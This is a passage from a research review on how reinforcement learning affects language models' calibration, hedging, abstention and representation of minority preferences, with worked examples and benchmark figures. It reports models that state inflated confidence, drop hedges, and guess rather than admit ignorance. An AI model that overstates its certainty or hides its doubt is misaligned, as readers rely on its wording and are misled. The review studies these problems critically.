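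Clipping made no difference to calibration in the toy task. GRPO had an ECE of 0.239 in all three settings: one update per batch, ten updates with the usual clipping limit of 0.2, and ten updates with a very tight limit of 0.001. The other methods stayed below 0.01 in all three.

The bias depends on every response in a group facing the same outcome. In ordinary question answering, a group often contains both right and wrong answers, which share one standard deviation, so the distortion should be different and may be smaller. Damani et al. and Tan et al. still left out the division by standard deviation.

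### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward creates a conflict. They define a model's confidence on a question as the average confidence of its possible responses, weighted by their probabilities. Their proof explicitly assumes that this average exceeds the model's accuracy on the question and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Improving calibration then means lowering the average by moving probability away from confident responses, which are more likely to be right. The update that improves calibration therefore opposes the update that improves accuracy.

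But the proof also treats accuracy as a fixed target when it computes the calibration update, even though accuracy changes with the model. Suppose right responses have a total probability of 40% and a confidence of 0.9, and wrong ones have a total probability of 60% and a confidence of 0.8. Average confidence is 0.84, which is 0.44 above accuracy. Moving ten percentage points of probability from right to wrong responses lowers average confidence to 0.83 but accuracy to 0.30, so the gap grows to 0.53. Such a move can never shrink the gap, because confidence lies between 0 and 1 and so its average can't fall by more than accuracy does. A model can also state a lower confidence after the same answer, without reducing accuracy. The proof therefore doesn't show that the two goals must conflict.

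Separating the rewards may still make training easier. In Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the model writes its reasoning and answer first, then a marker and its confidence. The tokens before the marker get an advantage based only on correctness, and the tokens after it get one based only on how close the stated confidence is to a target. The target is halfway between the share of right answers in the group and the correctness of the model's answer. If half the group is right, for example, the target is 75% for a right answer and 25% for a wrong one.

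| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3 | 0.258 |

The last row is the best evidence for separating the rewards, since removing the separation hurt both accuracy and calibration. It is less clear how much RLCR lowers accuracy. GRPO reached 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for a number and 57.4% when it did, so RLCR's accuracy was lower by either 3.9 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on which GRPO result is the baseline. In Damani and colleagues' own experiments, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point.

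Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It penalises the absolute distance from the target, so a model does best by stating the median target rather than the mean. If 60% of the answers in a group are right, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right would get the highest reward by always stating 80%, which is 20 points above the group's accuracy. Ma and colleagues' theorem that separate training is optimal assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

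This flaw doesn't predict which version works best in practice. If the target is only the group's accuracy, the best confidence to state is that accuracy, which would be calibrated. Yet that version had an ECE of 0.209, compared with 0.138 for the version that used only the correctness of each answer. A model has to estimate the target from the question and its own reasoning, and a target with a better optimum may be harder to learn.

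### Teaching a model to report its own disagreement

Another approach, suggested by the two models in the opening example, is to measure how much a model's samples disagree and train the model to state the result. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They sampled several answers to each question, converted them into vectors that represent their meaning, and computed an entropy from the similarities between the vectors. They then used questions with known answers to fit a curve that turns this entropy into a probability of error. Finally, they used GRPO to train the model to state that probability for an answer it had already given.

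The entropy-based version reduced ECE from 42.0% to 7.2% on trivia and general-knowledge questions, while a version with a Brier reward reduced it to 15.7%. The difference was larger on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, which neither version had trained on. There, ECE was 3.2% for the entropy-based version, 33.3% for the Brier version and 32.2% for the original model. The two trained versions were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

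The comparison may be unfair to the Brier reward. All the numbers in a group refer to the same fixed answer, so they are scored against the same outcome, and Bereket and Leskovec found a bias in this situation. Jenane and colleagues say that GRPO uses group-normalised rewards. If the normalisation included dividing by the standard deviation, it would have pushed the Brier version towards extreme numbers. The entropy-based target is a fixed number for each question, so the division wouldn't move its optimum.

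This method needs samples that disagree when the model is unsure. If earlier reinforcement learning had made the model give the same wrong answer every time, its samples would show little uncertainty for it to report. Losing answer-level entropy could therefore make this training less effective, even though a model with no entropy can state calibrated numbers once it has learned to.

Another experiment suggests that, even before calibration training, a model often has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), this training cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The network changed mainly in its later layers. The paper interprets this as the model learning to better translate an existing signal into a written number.

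### Evidence that stated confidence holds up better

Some results suggest that overconfidence in answer probabilities doesn't carry over into stated numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in early models trained with RLHF. Most of these models didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated answer probability from the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's expected calibration error was 0.140 by this measure and 0.068 for stated confidence. GPT-4's was 0.078 and 0.024.

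Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration further. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.234 when it gave one guess and 0.065 when it gave four. But stated confidence wasn't always better than confidence estimated from samples. Claude 1's stated confidence was the worse calibrated of the two on two of the three datasets. Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence had a lower ECE but was mostly worse at identifying which answers to trust.

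Newer models that reason at length before answering seem to do better still. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, although their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point.

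Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning itself, especially to exploring alternatives and backtracking. When they removed those parts from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked for its confidence again, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161. They also gave ordinary models three examples of such reasoning in the prompt, which lowered the ECE of GLM-4-32B on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029 without any training. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer did not consistently help.

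These comparisons don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, is a distilled model trained by SFT. The closest thing to a before-and-after test is to compare it with OR1-Preview, which its developers made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen. OR1-Preview's ECE was slightly worse, at 0.052 against 0.042 on TriviaQA and 0.219 against 0.195 on a second set of factual questions, but its AUROC was slightly better on both. In this pair, reinforcement learning hardly changed the quality of stated confidence.

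The paper compares Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning, which holds the network fixed. This comparison needs caution because the results for the thinking mode are identical to those for a different model, QwQ, to three decimal places on every dataset in the main results. One set is probably a copying error.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) broadly supports the advantage of reasoning models. It found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being right in five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.48 in the other models. The other models also gave coarser numbers, 91% of which were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. An overconfident model can still have a high correlation, and the study found that overconfidence increased as questions became harder.

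*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to evaluate the confidence that 15 models stated on 200 questions. More reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models weren't always better calibrated, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the human tester, while several with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random guesser.

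Recent models from different companies also vary widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models answering questions as agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. Both companies use extensive reinforcement learning, so the difference suggests that the details of training matter, but outsiders can't tell which details without access to the base models and training recipes.

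Stated confidence can be informative even when the numbers are wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its odds for each. The odds were miscalibrated, but the model tended to settle more of the conjectures to which it gave higher odds. The test doesn't show how the model judges problems it thinks it is unlikely to solve. The attempts also had no fixed budget, so success depended partly on how much effort went into each conjecture.

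## Hedging words and admitting ignorance

When an answer includes no numerical confidence level, readers can judge the model's confidence only from its wording. A model can hedge ("I think it's Canberra"), make a plain statement ("It's Canberra"), add a strengthener ("It's definitely Canberra"), or abstain ("I don't know").

A hedge is calibrated if answers with that hedge are right about as often as readers expect. For example, if readers take "I think" to mean about 70% confidence, about 70% of the answers with "I think" should be right. Some researchers instead measure faithfulness, which is whether the wording matches the model's own confidence, regardless of the facts. A model that states the same wrong answer without hedging in every sample is faithful, but if it does this often, its unhedged statements are badly calibrated.

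### Human feedback and the loss of hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the shortage of hedges in chat models to RLHF. They put 284 MMLU questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of answers included a hedge, a strengthener or anything in between. Prompts that asked the models to express their certainty raised this to about 65%.

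Averaged over all the prompts that asked for more than an answer, 20% of responses contained a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained a hedge. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but answers with strengtheners were still wrong almost half the time.

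To find where this began, the team compared three GPT-3 models: a base model, one trained with SFT and one trained with RLHF. The first two produced more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2's base and chat models showed the same reversal, but the chat models had gone through both SFT and RLHF. Only the GPT-3 comparison therefore suggests that RLHF was responsible, and it includes just one model per stage. The hedges that disappeared may not have been very informative, since the small base models described earlier hedged about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar topics.

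Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, paired with responses in 30 wordings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

The preference data behind that reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They didn't favour strengtheners either, which were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%). The counts don't control for content, so part of the pattern may be due to hedged answers being worse.

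The reward model seems to have exaggerated the annotators' preference. In the usual set-up, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers one text to the other. If that holds here, a gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges implies that people would prefer the plain statement 99.7% of the time. The test responses were short and unlike most of the training texts, which may explain part of the exaggeration, but training on these scores would strongly push a model to drop "I think".

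Newer work suggests that the shortage of hedging has continued. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises studies from 2025 in which models hedged little, apparently because decisive answers seem more helpful. The models also chose hedging words inconsistently.

### How readers take a plain statement

Losing hedges would matter less if readers treated a plain statement as neutral. Zhou and colleagues used a game to test this with 25 people in the United States. Players saw questions about obscure capitals, each with only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's". They had to decide whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. They were unlikely to know the capitals, so they had little but the wording to go on.

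Readers relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when its reply opened with a strengthener, and about as often when it opened with a plain statement. When the reply opened with a hedge, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. Deleting "I think" from a doubtful answer therefore increases readers' reliance on it about as much as replacing the phrase with "I'm certain".

Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether they had decided well. When Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, players made the right decision 97% of the time. For the second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds. Players decided correctly in 76% of those 20 rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, although the wording was accurate by then. For the third group, Marvin hedged five right answers. Players decided correctly in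 66% of the early rounds but in 98% of the later ones, so misplaced confidence had a more lasting effect than misplaced doubt. Actual readers may do worse than these players, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% to remove people who weren't trying.

### Why this differs from entropy collapse

A reward that penalises a phrase can remove it while entropy stays high. Suppose a model opens its answer with "I think it's" 70% of the time and with each of three plain openings 10% of the time. The reward is −1 for "I think it's" and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty of weight 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies each opening's original probability by exp(R/0.1), where R is that opening's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The last column shows the result when the reward for "I think it's" is +1 instead.

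| | Before training | Hedge penalised | Hedge rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's" | 70% | 0.01% | 99.998% |
| Each plain opening | 10% | 33.3% | under 0.001% |
| Entropy of the opening (nats) | 0.94 | 1.10 | under 0.001 |

The penalty almost eliminates the hedge, but entropy rises because the model now chooses evenly among three openings without a hedge. The reward doesn't depend on which city follows, so "Canberra" still has a 70% probability and the model is as unsure of the answer as before. Rewarding the hedge instead makes entropy collapse, and the model hedges on everything, including questions it always gets right, so readers can no longer use "I think" to judge how sure it is.

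For a hedge to be informative, its reward has to depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 if right and −0.3 if wrong, and a hedged answer earns 0.8 if right and 0 if wrong. If the probability of being right is p, the expected reward is 1.3p − 0.3 for the plain answer and 0.8p for the hedged one, so hedging earns more when p is below 60% and plain wording earns more above that. Like the scoring rules for stated numbers, this reward can train a model to express doubt usefully even if it words its answer to a given question the same way every time.

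An ordinary right-or-wrong reward can also remove useful hedges, even though it ignores wording. Suppose the model opens with "I think" before 20% of its correct answers ("Canberra") and 80% of its wrong ones. If 70% of its answers are correct, hedged answers are right 37% of the time and plain answers 90%. Relative to the average reward of 0.7, hedged openings have an average advantage of −0.33 and plain ones +0.20, so training makes the hedge rarer because it signals a likely error. This doesn't happen when the hedge follows the answer, as in "Canberra, I think". The answer is already fixed when the model generates the last two words, so hedged and plain endings earn the same reward and the average push on the hedge is zero.

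### Whether hedges match a model's own confidence

Models might use hedges consistently but give them meanings that differ from ours. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever 90% of its samples agreed, a reader could learn to interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such meanings across 13 models and 11 datasets. They asked each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They measured confidence in a sentence as the share of other samples that did not contradict it. They then defined a phrase's meaning for a model as the average confidence over all the model's sentences containing that phrase.

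These meanings were fairly stable within one dataset. The average from one set of questions predicted the model's confidence on similar questions with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error was 0.12 to 0.29.

Within a dataset, different phrases also expressed similar levels of confidence. The standard deviation across phrases was only 8% to 29% of the average, so if the average confidence was 0.8, most phrases would lie within about 0.06 to 0.23 of it. Larger models used each phrase more consistently but didn't distinguish better between phrases.

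Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 when Liu and Cohan counted sentences without a hedge as a separate category and 0.27 when they left those sentences out. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether such a model hedges than from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

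The way the study measures confidence may explain part of the narrow range. If a model's samples nearly always agree, every phrase will have an average confidence close to 1, however carefully the model chooses its words. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, but a few sentences at each end are enough to produce that range. A loss of answer-level entropy could therefore make hedges look unfaithful even if the wording hadn't changed. The study can't test this because it concentrated on models that had already been through RLHF.

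### Abstention after training on verifiable rewards

A right-or-wrong reward favours guessing over abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Penalising wrong answers doesn't change this if abstaining gets the same penalty.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others leave out a necessary fact, as when a dog owner gives a dose in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, which includes expressing uncertainty or adding caveats, so the benchmark partly measures hedging. A second language model judged the responses and matched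 human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

The study's most direct evidence about reinforcement learning comes from the checkpoints that Tülu 3's developers released after each stage of post-training. On most types of question, abstention improved through SFT and DPO, then declined after RLVR. The exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT. Results were consistent across the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

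The paper's best-known figure, an average drop of 24% in abstention, comes from a different comparison, between two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, and the instruction-tuned models they started from. Both learned to reason through SFT on written-out examples, so reinforcement learning on those models can't have caused the drop. It may come from the examples, which mostly end in a definite answer, or from reasoning itself. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, while abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and worsened on another.

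Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with reinforcement learning (PPO) on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They told the models to write "I don't know" in the answer box if they didn't know the answer. On UMWP, a set of maths word problems that people had made unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. Abstention fell for all four models on all three unanswerable test sets.

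They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. The model earned a reward on these only if it answered "I don't know". Each cell below gives the result of ordinary training, then the result of training that included the unanswerable problems. SelfAware is a set of unanswerable factual questions, and GSM8K problems all have answers.

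| Model | Abstention on UMWP (%) | Abstention on SelfAware (%) | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The same algorithm can therefore suppress abstention or teach it, depending on what earns the reward. The experiment doesn't support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge. "I don't know" earned zero on problems that had an answer, the same as a wrong answer, so the models were rewarded for recognising defective questions but not for admitting that a sound question was too hard. The tests also included no answerable factual questions, so a model could have scored 99% on SelfAware by abstaining whenever a question wasn't maths.

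Entropy may partly explain the results of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which barely learned to abstain when 10% of the problems were unanswerable but reached about 90% abstention when 30% were. Reinforcement learning can strengthen "I don't know" only if the model sometimes samples it, so an earlier entropy collapse could also leave a model with too few abstentions to reinforce. This is a conjecture, since neither paper relates its results to entropy.

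### Doubt words inside reasoning

Reasoning models often express doubt while they work and then leave it out of the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues had the judge read the reasoning as well as the final response, the judge found more expressions of uncertainty, but the final responses were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

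*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) calls such remarks epistemic verbalization. It argues that a model must write a doubt down before its later reasoning can use it. For example, after writing "Wait, is that correct?", the model can respond to that question in the tokens that follow. On this view, doubt words help the model solve the problem, and reinforcement learning could make them more common.

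*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) followed one such word, "wait", through the training of many open models. In 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that lacked the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of them "wait" still appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. OLMo 3 7B acquired the word during mid-training, a later phase of base training whose data included written-out reasoning. Its use of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens in that phase.

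In models that already used the word, reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on its frequency, even within GRPO-style training on maths. OLMo 3's own recipe raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues' version of GRPO, which had no KL penalty, produced no such increase from the same base model, and in another experiment it eliminated the use of "wait" that fine-tuning had introduced.

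A higher count of hedging words also doesn't mean more doubt. Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into partial solutions and checked whether the model wrote "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo 3's use of these words distinguished errors from correct steps better, but the model also wrote them more readily in general. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared the text before and after the point where a model settles on its final answer. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers on both sides, so their presence doesn't show that a model is still reconsidering.

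### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, argues that most tests encourage guessing because they reward right answers without penalising wrong ones. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and penalises wrong answers. The company also reports what it calls a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

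The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort and the Google models at high effort.

| Model | Share of unknown questions on which it guesses (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 |
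| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 |

These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, so fewer than 5% of all its responses were wrong guesses. A model that knows more can also guess more often when it doesn't know the answer. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 63% accuracy and a 51% guessing rate for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 50% and 15% for Argon. Wrong guesses therefore made up about 19% of Astra's responses and 7.5% of Argon's.

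The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test by removing questions that were public or had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting ambiguous ones. Argon's rate then fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of entropy, because they compare finished products that differ in base models, data and rewards. The developer of a model with a low rate may have rewarded abstention directly. But the figures show that the most capable models can differ more than tenfold in how readily they guess.

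### Separating entropy from the reward

No study appears to have held the reward fixed, varied entropy and counted hedges. Jin and colleagues compared four runs with different entropy bonuses, as such a study would, but they used maths problems and measured token probabilities. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) instead changed the reward while keeping the starting model and the data the same. Across five maths benchmarks, GRPO raised accuracy from 54.3% to 62.1%, but it also raised the ECE of a confidence estimate read from the network's internal state from 0.101 to 0.130. Adding a reward for greater confidence in promising partial solutions than in unpromising ones gave almost the same accuracy, 61.8%, and an ECE of 0.091. This shows that changing the reward can improve calibration, but it doesn't establish what role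 entropy plays.

A suitable experiment would train several copies of one model on the same factual questions with the same right-or-wrong reward. Entropy bonuses of different strengths would hold the copies' policy entropy at different levels, say 0.02, 0.1 and 0.4 nats. Researchers would then count hedges, strengtheners and abstentions on new questions, separately for right and wrong answers. Because the bonus changes the training objective, they should repeat the test with another way of maintaining entropy, such as clip-higher.

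The models should give their answer before any comment on it, since training can make a hedge that comes first rarer merely because it tends to precede wrong answers. Tracking neutral phrases that the starting model uses as often as its hedges would also help. If both disappear at the same rate, training is removing uncommon wording in general rather than doubt specifically.

Comparing models that start out hedging at different rates is another way to test whether entropy collapse or the reward controls hedging. If entropy collapse does, the most common wording should become even more common, so at low entropy a model that started by hedging 10% of its answers should hedge almost none, and one that started at 90% should hedge nearly all. If the reward does, hedging should change by about the same amount at every level of entropy.

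## Why training on one reward favours majority views

Variation between a model's samples means that some of them are wrong when a question has one right answer, but it can carry information when people disagree about the answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know how its customers' preferences are split, such as 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always names the more popular dish doesn't provide those proportions.

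### From votes to a reward

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A, which recommends the meat dish, and 30% prefer answer B, which recommends the vegan one. Under the commonly used Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two rewards is the log-odds of the vote, which here is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At the KL-penalised optimum derived earlier, training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A rather than B by exp(0.85/β).

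| Probability of A before | β | Probability of A after | Entropy before → after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70% | 0.69 → 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.69 → 0.002 |
| 70% | 1 | 84% | 0.61 → 0.43 |
| 10% | 1 | 21% | 0.33 → 0.51 |

The first row shows that training on a single reward doesn't have to make the model give only the majority view. The gap of 0.85 reflects the size of the majority, and the model's answers match that split. Entropy falls only because the starting model was more evenly split than the raters.

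In the second row, the raters and the reward are the same but the penalty is weaker. The odds on A rise to about 4,800 to 1, so entropy collapses and the model almost never gives the minority's answer.

The model in the third row already matched the raters before training, so training adds their opinion a second time. In the last row, the starting model's bias outweighs the raters' majority vote. Entropy rises, but the trained model still gives the minority's answer 79% of the time.

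The same arithmetic applies to style. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of raters prefer direct responses and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. If the model is equally likely to give either kind of response before training, and β = 0.1, the trained model would include the caveats in 1.7% of its answers.

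These figures assume that the reward keeps its original scale, but GRPO divides it by the standard deviation within each group of sampled answers. If eight of 16 answers are A and eight are B, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards for A and B differ by 0.85 or by 0.04, the difference for a 51% majority. A bare majority therefore pushes the model as strongly as a large one.

### Preference collapse

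Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, the trained model always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%. With a penalty of weight β = 1, the trained model's odds between two answers are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. A biased starting model therefore biases the result even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. If the starting model gives one answer a probability near zero, preference collapse follows because a moderate reward can't make up for it.

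The team found such lopsided starting points when they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model often put nearly all the probability on one response in a pair, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect differences in length are responsible, because a response's total probability shrinks with every extra token.

However, this evidence concerns particular wordings, and the same view can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model recommends the meat dish in one short sentence with a probability of 50%, and the vegan dish in 50 longer sentences, each with a probability of 1%. Comparing the meat sentence with any one of the vegan sentences gives a split of about 98 to 2 in favour of meat, even though the model recommends each dish half the time.

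Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1:

J = E[R(y)] + H(π)

At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(R), so A gets 70% wherever the model starts. This holds only if the bonus has a weight of exactly 1. With a weight of 0.1, A would get 99.98%, and with a weight of 2 it would get only 60%, so too large a bonus overrepresents the minority.

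Applying the bonus directly ruined the text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF, probably because almost all possible strings are meaningless and the bonus rewards spreading probability over them too. The team therefore applied the bonus only to responses to which the starting model gave a high enough probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

For Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this version reduced the mismatch (KL divergence) between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. That is still large, about the same as if the trained model were certain of an answer with a 21% probability under the reward model. The better-matched model also had lower entropy (0.79 against 1.05), so higher entropy didn't mean a closer match.

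*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) offers a more flexible correction, which gives separate weights to the two terms of the KL penalty. One term rewards entropy, and the other rewards answers that are probable under the starting model. If the entropy term has weight a and the other term has weight b, A's final odds are its starting odds raised to the power b/a, multiplied by exp(0.85/a). If A starts at 70%, a = b = 1 gives the 84% in the table, and lowering b to 0.5 gives 78%.

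They also prove that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. The second row of the table fits this, since the model's odds on A are about 2,000 times the raters' odds. The first row shows no amplification, so the size of the effect depends heavily on β and the starting model.

### Three sources of narrowing

Training can narrow the range of views a model expresses in three ways. The raters may include too few people who hold a view, averaging everyone's preferences into one reward may lose it, and optimisation may concentrate the model's outputs on the answers with the highest reward. Only the third is entropy collapse, and keeping entropy up doesn't fix the other two.

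Suppose 30% of customers prefer the meat dish, but 70% of the raters do. From a neutral start with β = 1, the model learns to recommend the meat dish 70% of the time. Its entropy is 0.61 nats, the same as that of the customers' opinions, but it favours the dish that only a minority of customers prefer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue for recruiting raters from different social positions. They think individual raters don't need to be balanced, because balanced output can come from many people who each take a clear stance. Whether it does depends on how training combines their judgments.

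*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual method, Bradley–Terry training, ranks answers by their Borda score when data is unlimited and the reward model is fully flexible. An answer's Borda score is how often raters prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose the restaurant adds a third option C, a cheese pizza. If 70% of raters rank the options A, C, B and 30% rank them B, C, A, the fitted rewards put A about 0.58 above C, and C the same distance above B.

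| | Raters' first choice | Model's answers (equal start, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A, meat dish | 70% | 53% |
| C, pizza | 0% | 30% |
| B, vegan dish | 30% | 17% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The model's answers are more varied than the raters' first choices, yet the minority's favourite gets little more than half its share.

A single reward can also go against the majority. If 51% of raters rank the options A, C, B and 49% rank them C, B, A, then C gets the highest reward, because everyone prefers it to B and only 51% prefer A to C. Halpern and colleagues' survey notes that this way of combining rankings rewards broad acceptability and can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

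Many pipelines discard the proportions even earlier by replacing a split vote with a single label for the majority's choice, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also describes. In the two-dish example, every label then favours A, and the best-fitting reward gap grows without limit instead of stopping at 0.85. Training on the vote shares avoids this.

Even exact vote shares don't show how strongly people feel. A 50–50 vote could come from raters who hardly care or from two camps with strong opposing views, and one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Some splits also don't reflect a real difference of opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters sometimes choose without having any underlying preference. If so, a model trained to preserve their disagreement would be reproducing noise.

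Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the choice of raters and the handling of disagreement separately in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. The team then trained separate models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and the models differed by about 3 to 5 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness.

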